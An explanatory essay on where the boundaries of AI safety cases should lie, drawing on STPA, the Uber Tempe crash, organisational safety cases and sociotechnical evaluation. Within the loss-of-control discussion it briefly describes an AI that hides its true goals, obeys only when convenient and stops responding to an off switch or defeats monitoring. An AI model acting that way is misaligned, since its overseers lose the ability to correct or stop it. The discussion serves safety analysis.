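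The provider must also give a complete, documented argument that the change will meet its safety criteria and continue to meet them. Under the regulation, this is a "safety assessment", but it amounts to a safety case with a deployment boundary.

The same regulation requires less of other organisations, such as a company that supplies navigation signals. They have to argue only that their service will behave as specified in a specified context, which is the conditional guarantee that supporters of the technical boundary want. The air traffic service provider has to account for how its controllers use the service. The regulation therefore uses both boundaries and assigns responsibility for each.

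This arrangement may be harder to copy for AI. An air traffic service provider trains its controllers and writes their procedures, so it has evidence about how they work and the authority to change it. A hospital is in a similar position with its nurses. The developer of a general-purpose model has that evidence and authority only within its own organisation, because its users may be strangers with free accounts.

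### Assuring the developer as well as the product

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* that outsiders should assess AI companies as a whole. People usually ask whether a particular model is safe. He wants them to ask more often whether the company that makes it will cause catastrophic risks, which he thinks can't be answered by assessing the model's safety alone.

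His strongest reason is what he calls the Volkswagen problem. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when they detected an emissions test, so the results were useless as evidence about cars on the road. An AI company under enough pressure could likewise give testers a safer system than the one it uses or sells. More tests of the system provided would not reveal this, because it might not be the system in use. Even a purely technical safety case therefore assumes that the company is honest. An auditor could compare the tested version with the one running on the company's servers, but only if the company granted access to all the relevant servers.

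Some protections also belong to the company more than to any one product. Whether thieves can steal a model depends partly on how quickly the company patches its software and whether employees can open their work accounts on personal phones. Spotting misuse can depend on staff as well. Requests for help finding flaws in an open-source program might come from its maintainers or from an agency that plans to attack it. The requests could look identical, so someone has to investigate the accounts behind them.

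Brundage is also concerned that a review triggered by a product launch misses systems that a company uses only internally. A company might keep its most capable model for its own research and sell smaller models derived from it. OpenAI reviews a model's safety before employees start using it, but outsiders who look only at launches would never see that review.

Brundage also argues that companies are easier to assess because they change more slowly than their products. When he wrote, he believed that no leading developer had publicly updated its safety policy more than four times, while each had launched more systems than that and kept changing them. It also isn't clear what counts as one system. OpenAI's o3 model gave different test results depending on how much computing power it could use for each answer, and it also became part of a research agent called Deep Research. If OpenAI gave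 that agent much more computing power, it would be unclear whether it was still the same system, but it would still be clear which company ran it.

This last argument is weaker than the others. A policy that changes only once a year can still change for the worse, and a company can faithfully follow an inadequate policy. A company's culture may also be hard to measure, even though the company is easy to identify. Brundage accepts that assessors still have to examine individual systems, partly because they can't tell whether a company follows its policy without looking at some of the details.

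He proposes "organizational safety cases", which would include the safety cases for a company's systems and add evidence about the company itself. This evidence would cover how the company uses its computing power and what independent evaluators found when they examined its security. The company would also have to show that people are likely to find and fix any serious breach of its policies, for example with evidence of whistleblower protections and a strong safety culture. OpenAI's description of its own safety reviews has no equivalent of this last requirement.

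Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reach a similar view from traditional safety engineering. They criticise AI safety cases that concentrate on the finished model at release. An aircraft engine is safe to use because its makers took careful decisions throughout its development, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. A developer who reports only that tests of the model found nothing wrong has likewise described one check, and has left out the other checks and the decisions made during development.

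To fill this gap, they sketch an argument that covers development, deployment and the period after release. For the risk that a model helps someone build a chemical or biological weapon, the developer might begin by removing dangerous facts from the training data. The collection is too large to remove them all, so the developer also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Some requests will still succeed, so it adds another method to reduce the remaining risk. Finally, a named risk owner decides whether to accept what is left or spend more on reducing it. A hazard log, a running record of hazards and the actions taken on them, lets other people check whether this happened.

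The comparison with aircraft engines is limited because engineers can often work out how a design decision will affect an engine, while AI developers are much less able to predict how a training decision will affect a model. Habli and colleagues say that designing for safety may be one of the hardest objectives to achieve with frontier models because of the way companies develop them. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for an engine, and the safety case has to rely more on testing.

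### Whether organisations matter more for capable models

People disagree about how far AI safety cases should rely on arguments about the developer's organisation. The dispute concerns *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The paper explains how safety cases can inform decisions about frontier AI.

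Feakins and colleagues, including Habli, criticise the paper, which they say implies that arguments about organisational and training culture are relevant only to "low-capability systems". Habli and colleagues also cite the paper approvingly, quoting its statement that frontier AI safety cases should make arguments about "more than just the technical system".

The two readings are compatible. Someone could want arguments about more than the technical system and still think that arguments about culture carry weight only for weaker models. But the quoted statement is direct, whereas Feakins and colleagues infer the restriction to weaker models.

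The institute's other writing gives little support to the restriction. In a 2024 post about safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time, AISI expected the evidence to cover the deployment context and "organisation within the AI company". In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post introducing the disputed paper, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues leave organisation-wide policy to the company's safety framework. A safety case might then include little about the organisation simply because the framework covers it. Neither post makes clear what the paper meant by "low-capability systems".

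There is a sensible reason to give arguments about culture less weight as models become more capable. Evidence that a developer is careful and trains its staff well may be enough for a model that can do little damage, but nobody should accept it on its own for a model that could cause a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues argue that having a safe organisation around a system matters more when the system is more capable and opaque. Both can be true, because good management can be necessary without being sufficient.

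The earlier calculation about repeated attempts to cause a catastrophe supports their point. Over 100 attempts, the risk was about 5% if managers withdrew the system after the first alarm and 63% if they ignored the alarms. If a less capable system succeeded once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 100, and got caught just as often, the risk would be about 0.05% if managers withdrew it and 1% if they didn't. The managers' response changes the risk by 58 percentage points for the more capable system and by about 1 point for the less capable one.

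A safety case for the more capable system therefore needs good evidence that the managers would act on an alarm. That evidence can't all come from inside the company. Withdrawing a successful model would cost investors money and might lead customers to switch to a competitor. Managers may find it easier to withdraw the model if a regulator can order them to.

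## The case for including everyone who exercises control

A regulator can order a company to withdraw a dangerous product only if it has the power to do so and learns of the danger in time. If the boundary stops at the company, the safety case has to assume that both conditions hold. A control-structure boundary also includes the regulator and the legislature, so the author has to argue that they do.

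Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the model behind this boundary, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in 2004. She developed it in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, had already drawn society in layers in 1997, with government, regulators, companies, managers and staff as levels of one system and the hazardous work at the bottom.

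### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In traditional hazard analysis, the analyst divides the system into components, estimates how likely each one is to fail and combines the estimates. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the components behave the same way together as they do alone. That assumption was accurate enough for older electromechanical systems, but software makes systems so complex that their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw.

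One example comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries sailed, the cars moved with their engines off, so the device disabled them and nobody could drive them ashore. The ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. The device had worked as its makers intended, so a test of the device on its own would have found no fault.

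STAMP looks for lapses of control instead, and air traffic control can illustrate its vocabulary:

- A safety constraint is a condition that has to hold to prevent a hazard. For example, aircraft in flight must stay a minimum distance apart.
- A controller is a person, organisation or program that enforces constraints on some process. Here the controller is the air traffic control centre and the process is the traffic.
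- A control action is something the controller does to change the process, such as telling a pilot to climb.
- Feedback is information about the process that gets back to the controller, such as an aircraft's position on radar.
- A process model is the controller's picture of the process. In *STPA intro*, Thomas (2018) includes in it the current state of the process and the ways in which that state can change.

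A controller with a wrong process model can give a dangerous instruction for a sensible reason. If staff at the centre believe a runway is empty when it isn't, clearing an aircraft to land there looks to them like the right decision.

The same loop repeats at every level. The pilot controls the autopilot, the centre controls the pilot, a regulator controls the centre by setting rules, and a legislature controls the regulator through its powers and budget. Instructions go down the hierarchy, and feedback such as inspection results and accident reports comes back up. Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly enough to include insurance, the courts, workplace culture and self-interest. They also warn that an arrow from one controller to another means only that a way to give the instruction exists, not that anyone obeys it.

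### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method that analysts use to look for hazards in this way before an accident happens. It has four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, draws the system boundary, identifies the hazards and turns each hazard into a safety constraint.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows the controllers, their control actions and their feedback.
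3. Go through the control actions and ask how each could be unsafe.
4. Work out why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a safe one might have no effect.

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A release of toxic gas from a chemical plant is therefore a hazard even if the wind nearly always carries the gas away from the town. The analyst doesn't have to estimate how often the wind changes before deciding that the plant must not release the gas.

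For the third step, the slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* list four possibilities from Leveson. A controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, or may give an unsafe one. It may also give a safe command too early or too late, or stop too soon or continue for too long.

### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator. It published its findings in *Collision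 Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object that isn't moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
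| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and then predicts that it will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and begins a one-second wait |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The wait ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
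| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The software detected the pedestrian early enough but never identified her as crossing. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving across the road. It also could not assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

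Uber's engineers had added the one-second wait because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During the wait, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. After the wait, the car would brake if braking within the software's limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

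### Who controlled the car

The NTSB didn't use STPA, but its findings contain the information an analyst would need for the second step. The loss is a death, the hazard is that the car comes too close to a person on the road, and the constraint is that the car must keep a safe distance. Five controllers had some part in enforcing that constraint.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback available |
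|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Steers and brakes the car | Radar, lidar (laser distance sensors) and cameras |
| Operator | Takes over from the software | Her view of the road, the alerts and a tablet |
| Uber | Designs the software; trains, assigns and disciplines operators | Video of the operators, reports from colleagues, records of earlier crashes |
| State of Arizona | Permits, restricts or suspends testing | Test plans, if it asks for them |
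| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | Sets vehicle safety standards and publishes guidance | Companies' safety self-assessments, if they submit them |

The software's unsafe control action was to withhold hard braking when a person was in the car's path. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, its process model represented the person as an object standing still or travelling along the next lane.

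The operator's control action came too late. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. She also lacked some feedback, because the software gave no alert when the one-second wait began. An alert might not have saved the pedestrian, since the operator would still have had little more than a second to react.

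Uber took an unsafe control action in the autumn of 2017, when it went from two operators per car to one. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber thought a new tablet made that task simple enough for the driver. But the second operator could also notice hazards and remind the driver to watch the road. The NTSB concluded that removing this person took away a layer of protection and gave the driver more to do.

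Uber rarely used the feedback it had about its operators. A camera filmed them on every trip, but supervisors usually watched the video only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash before it happened. The change from two operators to one probably weakened supervision further, because it removed the colleague best placed to report her. A manager who considered staffing and supervision separately could easily have missed that connection.

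Knowledge of the road also didn't reach every part of Uber. Its trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators they routinely encountered them. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Yet its engineers had designed software that didn't allow for people crossing away from crosswalks.

Arizona failed to give a command that safety required. It did not make companies apply for permission to test self-driving cars with a person inside, or explain how they would keep that person attentive. As a result, it had no feedback about Uber's plans. The state had a powerful control action, since the governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash.

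The federal regulator also lacked feedback. NHTSA had encouraged companies to submit safety self-assessments covering 12 areas, but it didn't require them or evaluate the ones it received. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

There was also a gap between what these two authorities regulated. Traditionally, NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. In Uber's car, the software drove while a person supervised it, and the NTSB pointed out that it might not be obvious which was in control. NHTSA had no standard for the software, and Arizona had no special requirements for the person.

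### What a technical boundary would have left out

A technical safety case would have covered the software's classifications, the one-second wait and the timing of the alert. It would also have covered Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber did this partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other.

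These technical choices mattered a great deal. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, got similar results with a real car and a dummy on a closed course. Uber also reran the crash in simulation with software from six months later, and the car braked in time.

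Better engineering would probably have prevented this one pedestrian's death, whatever Arizona did, which supports the technical boundary. But a technical case would also have had to assume that an attentive operator takes over in an emergency. Uber relied on this assumption when it suppressed braking and switched off Volvo's systems. On the night of the crash, the operator was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. A guarantee is worth very little if its main condition fails that often. The evidence about operators' attention was in Uber's videos, staffing decisions and disciplinary records, all of which a safety case with a deployment boundary would have included.

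The evidence for extending the boundary beyond the company is weaker. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. It criticised NHTSA in its findings but not in its statement of cause. Nobody can rerun the crash with a different permit system, as engineers can with different software.

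Pennsylvania is the closest comparison. In July 2018 it published guidance strongly influenced by the Tempe crash. A company that wanted a permit had to describe its measures against inattention. To test above 25 mph, it needed either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. Six companies applied, and the state asked all six for more information before granting permits. In a review like this, regulators would have asked Uber about the weaknesses that mattered in Tempe. It's less clear how much difference the answers would have made, because the NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether state rules made testing safer.

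Regulators can also take control actions that backfire. California requires self-driving car companies to report how often their software hands control back to the operator or the operator takes over. Critics have pointed out that a company can improve its figures by setting the software to keep driving for longer in difficult situations, which would make the cars more dangerous. Including the regulator in the boundary means checking whether its rules have this kind of effect, as well as whether it has rules at all.

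### Where STPA itself puts the boundary

STPA doesn't require every analyst to include all five controllers. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) has the analyst choose the boundary in the first step, before drawing the control structure. Leveson and Thomas call a system an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and they recommend including the parts that the system's designers have some control over. At a nuclear power plant, for example, the engineers can control the release of radioactive material, so the release is a hazard of the plant. They can't control the wind, which is part of the environment, and they may not control where the nearest city is.

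Long describes this criterion as usual practice in safety assurance, and it is the main argument for the technical boundary. People can apply it correctly and still draw different boundaries, because they control different things. An Uber software engineer could change the one-second wait and the alert. Uber's managers could also change the number of operators and how often supervisors watched the video. Arizona's governor could set conditions for every company that tested in the state.

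The handbook's rule therefore doesn't show that a company must argue in its own safety case that its regulator is competent. Uber couldn't have made Arizona review its plans. But a company can find out what the levels above it actually do and rely only on that. If Uber had drawn the control structure in 2017, it would have seen that nobody outside the company was checking its operators. It could have filled the gap by commissioning an external review, as it did after the crash.

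A state deciding whether to allow a technology is in a different position, because it controls its own rules and inspections. It therefore has good reason to want a control-structure boundary, which would include claims about its own conduct as well as the companies'. No single company could supply the evidence for all these claims.

### From cars to AI in general

STPA can also help with the reviews inside an AI company. In OpenAI's account of its safety process, a board committee oversees the people who approve its models. An analyst using STPA would ask which decisions the committee can reverse, what it learns about a model and whether it learns this early enough to act. If the committee heard about a problem only after the model's release, it would have a control action but no timely feedback.

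In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to AI systems that people can no longer reliably direct or stop. They start with a simple loop in which a person controls a process that contains an AI, then ask how the AI could make the controller, the process or any channel between them go wrong.

One scenario concerns an off switch. The person in charge assumes that the AI has the goals its designers intended. It actually has other goals and follows instructions only when they don't interfere with those goals. Because the person's process model is wrong, they may let the AI keep running when they should stop it. By the time they discover the mistake, the AI may not respond to the switch.

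The paper also highlights control actions that come too late or last for the wrong length of time, because an AI may act much faster than the person supervising it. In Tempe, the operator looked up one second before the crash, too late to prevent it. An AI agent can take many actions in the time a person needs to read one alert.

STPA may work for AI because analysts already apply it to people, who can also be hard to understand and may deceive those in charge of them. Analysts have also applied it to large organisations, in which a chief executive controls thousands of employees who together know far more than the executive. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues accept that this comparison has limits, since an AI may differ from people in speed and in how widely it can deceive.

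Their paper gives less support for a wide boundary than its diagrams suggest. The diagrams show layers of managers, executives, regulators and law above the person who controls the AI, but the detailed analysis considers those layers only for how they affect the constraints that the person works under. For instance, regulators may have set no constraints because AI is developing too quickly, or may have made them too vague to apply. The paper also covers only systems in operation, so it leaves out training, where developers have most influence over what an AI will try to do.

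The paper's most important warning concerns AI systems far more capable than people. If nobody could control such a system, it could have no effective control structure, and adding controllers to the diagram wouldn't help. The paper argues that the analysis could still be useful, because it might show designers that they are about to build something uncontrollable and shouldn't. But this depends on the analysis being right, and an analyst might draw an off switch and a monitoring team, find no flaw in either and wrongly conclude that the system was under control. A safety case would need separate evidence that the AI couldn't defeat these controls or wouldn't try.

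### Knowing when to stop

Critics can object that a boundary based on control has no natural end. Congress oversees NHTSA, and voters elect Congress. Uber's investors and competitors also influenced the company. If the boundary includes everyone with some influence, the author will never finish the safety case.

Leveson and Thomas address part of this problem by starting with a coarse model. They suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and beginning the control structure with a few broad controllers, which the analyst refines where necessary. For example, three pilots can begin as one "flight crew". This keeps the detail manageable, but it doesn't tell the analyst how far up the control hierarchy to go.

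A workable test for including another controller is whether anyone who will use the analysis could change what that controller does or compensate for it. The NTSB set its boundary in roughly this way. It addressed its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, NHTSA and an association of state vehicle authorities, all of which could act on them, and made none to Congress. For a company's own safety case, the test would usually include fewer controllers.

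An analyst can still make mistakes when applying this test. Beside the crash site, the central strip of the road had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, despite signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing there. After the crash, the city of Tempe replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. The city therefore had some control over where people crossed, but an analyst who followed the chain of authority upwards from the car would not have reached it. Investigators couldn't establish how the pedestrian got to the central strip, so the bricks may have played no part in her death. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no hazard analysis method guaranteed to find every hazard.

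### Doing without probabilities

Another objection is that STPA doesn't produce probabilities. A safety case often has to show that a risk is below some number, such as the one-in-ten-million chance per year in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case, and even a thorough list of unsafe control actions can't show this.

The omission is deliberate. The *STPA Primer* traces the method to systems theory rather than reliability theory, the branch of engineering that calculates how often parts fail. Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities make sense only for events that follow a statistical pattern, and that software and people don't meet this condition. The Uber software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions because its engineers had designed it to do that whenever a classification changed, not because it failed at random.

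This is a good reason not to invent a failure rate for the software, but it doesn't make every probability meaningless. People can count how often pedestrians cross away from crosswalks and how often operators look at their phones. Some analysts also want at least a ranking, to know which problem to fix first. Berger's *STPA Guide* adds optional extensions to the method and lists the Risk Priority Number among its keywords. Engineers usually calculate this score by multiplying ratings for how severe a failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. The score can help them set priorities, but it isn't a probability and can't show that a numerical target has been met.

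A better approach is to use STPA to find the controls that matter and then measure those that can be measured. Uber's video checks are an example. The operator had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode since her training. If supervisors had watched the video of each trip with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that they watched at least one of hers would have been

1 − (1 − *q*)⁷³.

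The chance that they would have watched at least one of her trips is about 52% if they watched 1% of trips and about 98% if they watched 5%. Watching one would have helped only if she had been using her phone on that trip and Uber had then acted. Even so, the calculation replaces a vague claim about "adequate supervision" with one that a company can support with records and an auditor can check.

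No calculation of this kind includes the pedestrian. She controlled neither the car nor the tests, and because Arizona required no application, road users had none to object to. In the first step of STPA, the analyst asks the stakeholders what losses they want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas's examples of stakeholders are users, producers, customers and operators, and she was none of these. Their sample list of losses does include injury to people, so an analyst would have tried to protect her. But an analyst who didn't think of people like her as stakeholders would not have asked them what they stood to lose.

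## The case for including affected society

The pedestrian in Tempe falls inside a societal boundary because the car could hurt her. The argument for a boundary this wide draws heavily on a paper about fairness, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, by Andrew Selbst and colleagues (2019). They warn machine-learning researchers about a "framing trap", the failure to model the whole system over which a social criterion, such as fairness, has to hold.

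Their example is a risk score that helps a judge make decisions about a defendant, such as whether to hold them in jail before trial. A developer can check that the scores are equally accurate for different racial groups. But the judge makes the decision, and may follow the score for some defendants and overrule it for others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software recommends release for 60% of defendants in each of two groups, and that judges follow 90% of those recommendations for one group and 70% for the other. If judges release nobody else, they release 54% of the first group and 42% of the second, even though the software recommended release at the same rate for both.

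In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a similar argument about the safety of systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Drawing on Leveson, they argue that evaluators can't tell whether such a system is safe by testing only its technical parts, because harm also depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what setting.

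### Three layers of evaluation

They divide safety evaluation into three layers according to what the evaluator studies.

Capability evaluation covers the AI system's technical parts, including the training data and filters. Evaluators run benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with known right answers), ask people to rate outputs, or attack the system to see what they can get it to produce. They can measure how often a model makes factual errors, whether it does worse in some languages than others, or how much energy it uses per answer. These results can give early warning of harm, but the harm happens outside the test.

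Human-interaction evaluation covers the people who use the system or see its outputs. Evaluators study whether the system works for these people, which groups it works less well for, and whether people come to trust it too much. To do this, they run experiments with users, interview users or monitor how people use a product after release.

Systemic-impact evaluation covers whatever the system becomes part of, such as an economy, an ecosystem or a single hospital. Evaluators can run a pilot, compare conditions before and after deployment, or forecast the system's effects from those of similar technologies. A pilot can mislead because an effect that is real in one firm may disappear once every firm has the same software.

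Evaluators can use findings in one layer to decide what to look for in another. Energy use per answer is a capability measurement, but the environmental damage also depends on the local electricity grid and on where a data centre gets its cooling water. If a product works badly for one group of users, that group may later fall behind in the wider economy. Society also influences the model, because the opinions of the people who label training data affect what it learns. Evaluators don't have to work through the layers in order. An economist, for example, can study the effects of a comparable technology before anyone has trained the model.

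### Harms that appear only at scale

Some effects are too small to find in a study of individual users. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of its users who believe a false health claim from 10% to 10.1%. Among 50 million users, that is 50,000 more people with a false belief. To detect the difference in an experiment that gives the chatbot to one group and not to another, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), a researcher would need about

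2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.001² ≈ 1.4 million

people in each group. A sound experiment with 2,000 participants would almost certainly miss the effect. Weidinger and colleagues mention the link between social media and eating disorders in teenagers, which people suspected long before they had evidence for it.

Other effects arise only across multiple deployments. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many people rely on the same system and their work becomes more alike. In hiring, for example, three employers might each screen applicants with software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If the three programs make mistakes independently, the chance that all three reject a qualified applicant is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If all three employers use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, the chance is 1 in 10.

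The error rate at each employer is 10% in both scenarios, so three separate safety cases, each bounded at the deployment, would look the same in both. Only someone who considers all the employers together can see that some applicants are now shut out of every job. In practice, different programs would make some of the same mistakes, which would narrow the difference between the scenarios. No employer could solve the problem alone, but the model's supplier knows how many employers it sells to and could make a claim about the problem in its own safety case.

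### Misinformation at each layer

In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example to show what each layer of evaluation contributes.

At the capability layer, an evaluator can measure how often a system produces false content. Some tests compare a model's statements with Wikipedia. Another, TruthfulQA, measures how often a model repeats falsehoods learned from imitating human writing. But false content isn't always harmful. Few people would believe a video of a cat scuba diving, for example, so evaluators also need to know how credible the output is. Automatic scores can measure how closely generated images resemble real ones, but critics have found that these scores match human perceptions of quality poorly.

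At the human-interaction layer, the evaluator finds out whether people believe the content and whether it changes their views or behaviour. The findings can change the verdict on a safeguard. For example, labelling AI-generated images looks like an improvement in any test of the software, but there is some evidence that when people see labels on some false content, they find unlabelled content more believable. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, and Weidinger and colleagues want it tested for generative AI.

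Suppose that without labels people believe 30% of the fake pictures they see. With labels, they believe 10% of the labelled fakes and 40% of the unlabelled ones. If the developer labels a share *c* of the fakes, people believe 0.1*c* + 0.4(1 − *c*) of them overall. This is below 30% only if *c* is more than a third. These invented figures show how a labelling tool that works as designed could lead people to believe more fakes than before.

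At the systemic layer, evaluators can track public trust in the media, or measure how much of what people read and watch is false and synthetic. They can also compare places with different access to an AI system, as researchers did to study its effect on activity at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Studies like these can measure a system's effects only after many people have adopted it.

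One of these systemic harms doesn't require a false output. Once people know that AI can produce convincing video, someone filmed doing wrong can dismiss the genuine footage as fake. No test of a model's outputs would find this harm, because no model produced the footage. Capability results alone could support the claim that a model rarely makes factual errors, but not the claim that it leaves the public no worse informed.

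### What evaluators measured in 2023 and since

Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew had been applied to generative AI by 10 October 2023. Of these, 85.6% measured capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact, according to the accompanying article, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023). Rauh, Marchal and colleagues followed up with a systematic search up to 15 December 2023, reported in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024). They reviewed more than 200 evaluations and again found few outside the capability layer, although the balance was better for some risks, such as socioeconomic harm.

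Both reviews counted existing evaluations, which is a poor measure of their quality. Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of harms such as stereotyping and toxic language, but 23% measured bias through associations between occupations and male or female gender. Two popular tests of this kind were originally designed to check whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later reused them as general tests of social bias, although they do not cover age, disability, religion or class.

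These figures describe the field in 2023, and later surveys don't update them directly. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources from outside evaluators. It found that developers' own reporting on social impact was sparse, often superficial, and declining in areas such as environmental impact. Because the study counted reports and sources, its results can't show whether systemic evaluations still make up about 5% of the total. But they give no reason to think developers have closed the gap themselves.

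The capability layer has gaps too. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the systemic risks that developers of general-purpose models are asked to assess under European Union rules. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Someone who favours the technical boundary could fairly argue that evaluators should fill these gaps before they assess effects on society as a whole.

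More recent work considers the setting in which people use a model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a system's outputs change with the mode of interaction and access to web search, and criticised benchmarks for testing a form of access most users never use. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) scores models on behaviour that may affect the people who talk to them. Although both bring evaluation closer to the user, neither measures effects on society as a whole.

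### Whom they hold responsible

Weidinger and colleagues give the main responsibility for each layer to whoever is best placed to evaluate it:

- AI developers evaluate capability, because they know the system best and can change it.
- Application developers, who build products on a model, evaluate human interaction. They can often see how customers use the product when nobody else can.
- Governments, civic groups and other third parties evaluate systemic impact. They may have expertise in a field such as public health, and governments can follow an effect for many years.

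Everyone keeps some responsibility for every layer, and a company that builds both a model and a product has both roles. In practice, developers still run most of the evaluations that inform a release. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about their most advanced models, and found that 68% were internal. Some of the outside evaluators received funding from the developers whose models they helped evaluate.

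This division of labour gives a developer a reason to leave society out of its own safety case, and the people who proposed it worked for a developer. But they still leave developers with some responsibility. They say that developers can often control interactions between the layers, and that the usage data application developers hold could help measure systemic impact. A government can't study how millions of people use a chatbot if the company doesn't share its records.

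### From a measurement to a claim about justice

An evaluation provides a measurement, but a safety case also needs a claim that the measurement supports. If trust in the news fell by two percentage points after a model's release, somebody would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues think legitimate institutions or processes should set such thresholds, such as expert groups, democratic bodies or deliberation that includes the people affected.

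Habli and colleagues offer a claim of the right kind in their justice argument, part of the ethics module of the BIG argument. The top claim is that the distribution of the system's benefits, the tolerable risk that remains after safety measures, and tolerable limits on people's autonomy is "equitable across all affected stakeholders".

The author supports the claim partly by taking these matters one at a time, with arguments that the system does some good, causes no unjustified harm and doesn't unduly restrict anyone's autonomy. The author then has to consider them together and support three further claims:

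- No group has an unacceptable combination of roles, such as bearing risk without getting any benefit.
- Deploying the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities.
- Good reasons justify the trade-offs that remain. One way to look for them is reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree.

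### A district the satellite covers poorly

The wildfire alert shows what these claims could require. A hypothetical province has 1,000 wildfires a year, 100 of them in a district of steep valleys where ridges and cloud often hide the ground from the satellite. Neither the district nor the figures come from Habli and colleagues.

| | Valley district | Rest of the province | Whole province |
|---|---|---|---|
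| Wildfires | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Fires the instrument acquires | 40 | 800 | 840 |
| Fires the service identifies | 32 | 768 | 800 |
| Share of acquired fires identified | 80% | 96% | 95.2% |
| Share of all fires identified | 32% | 85.3% | 80% |

The service meets its 95% target for acquired fires, yet it raises no alert for 68 of the valley's 100 fires.

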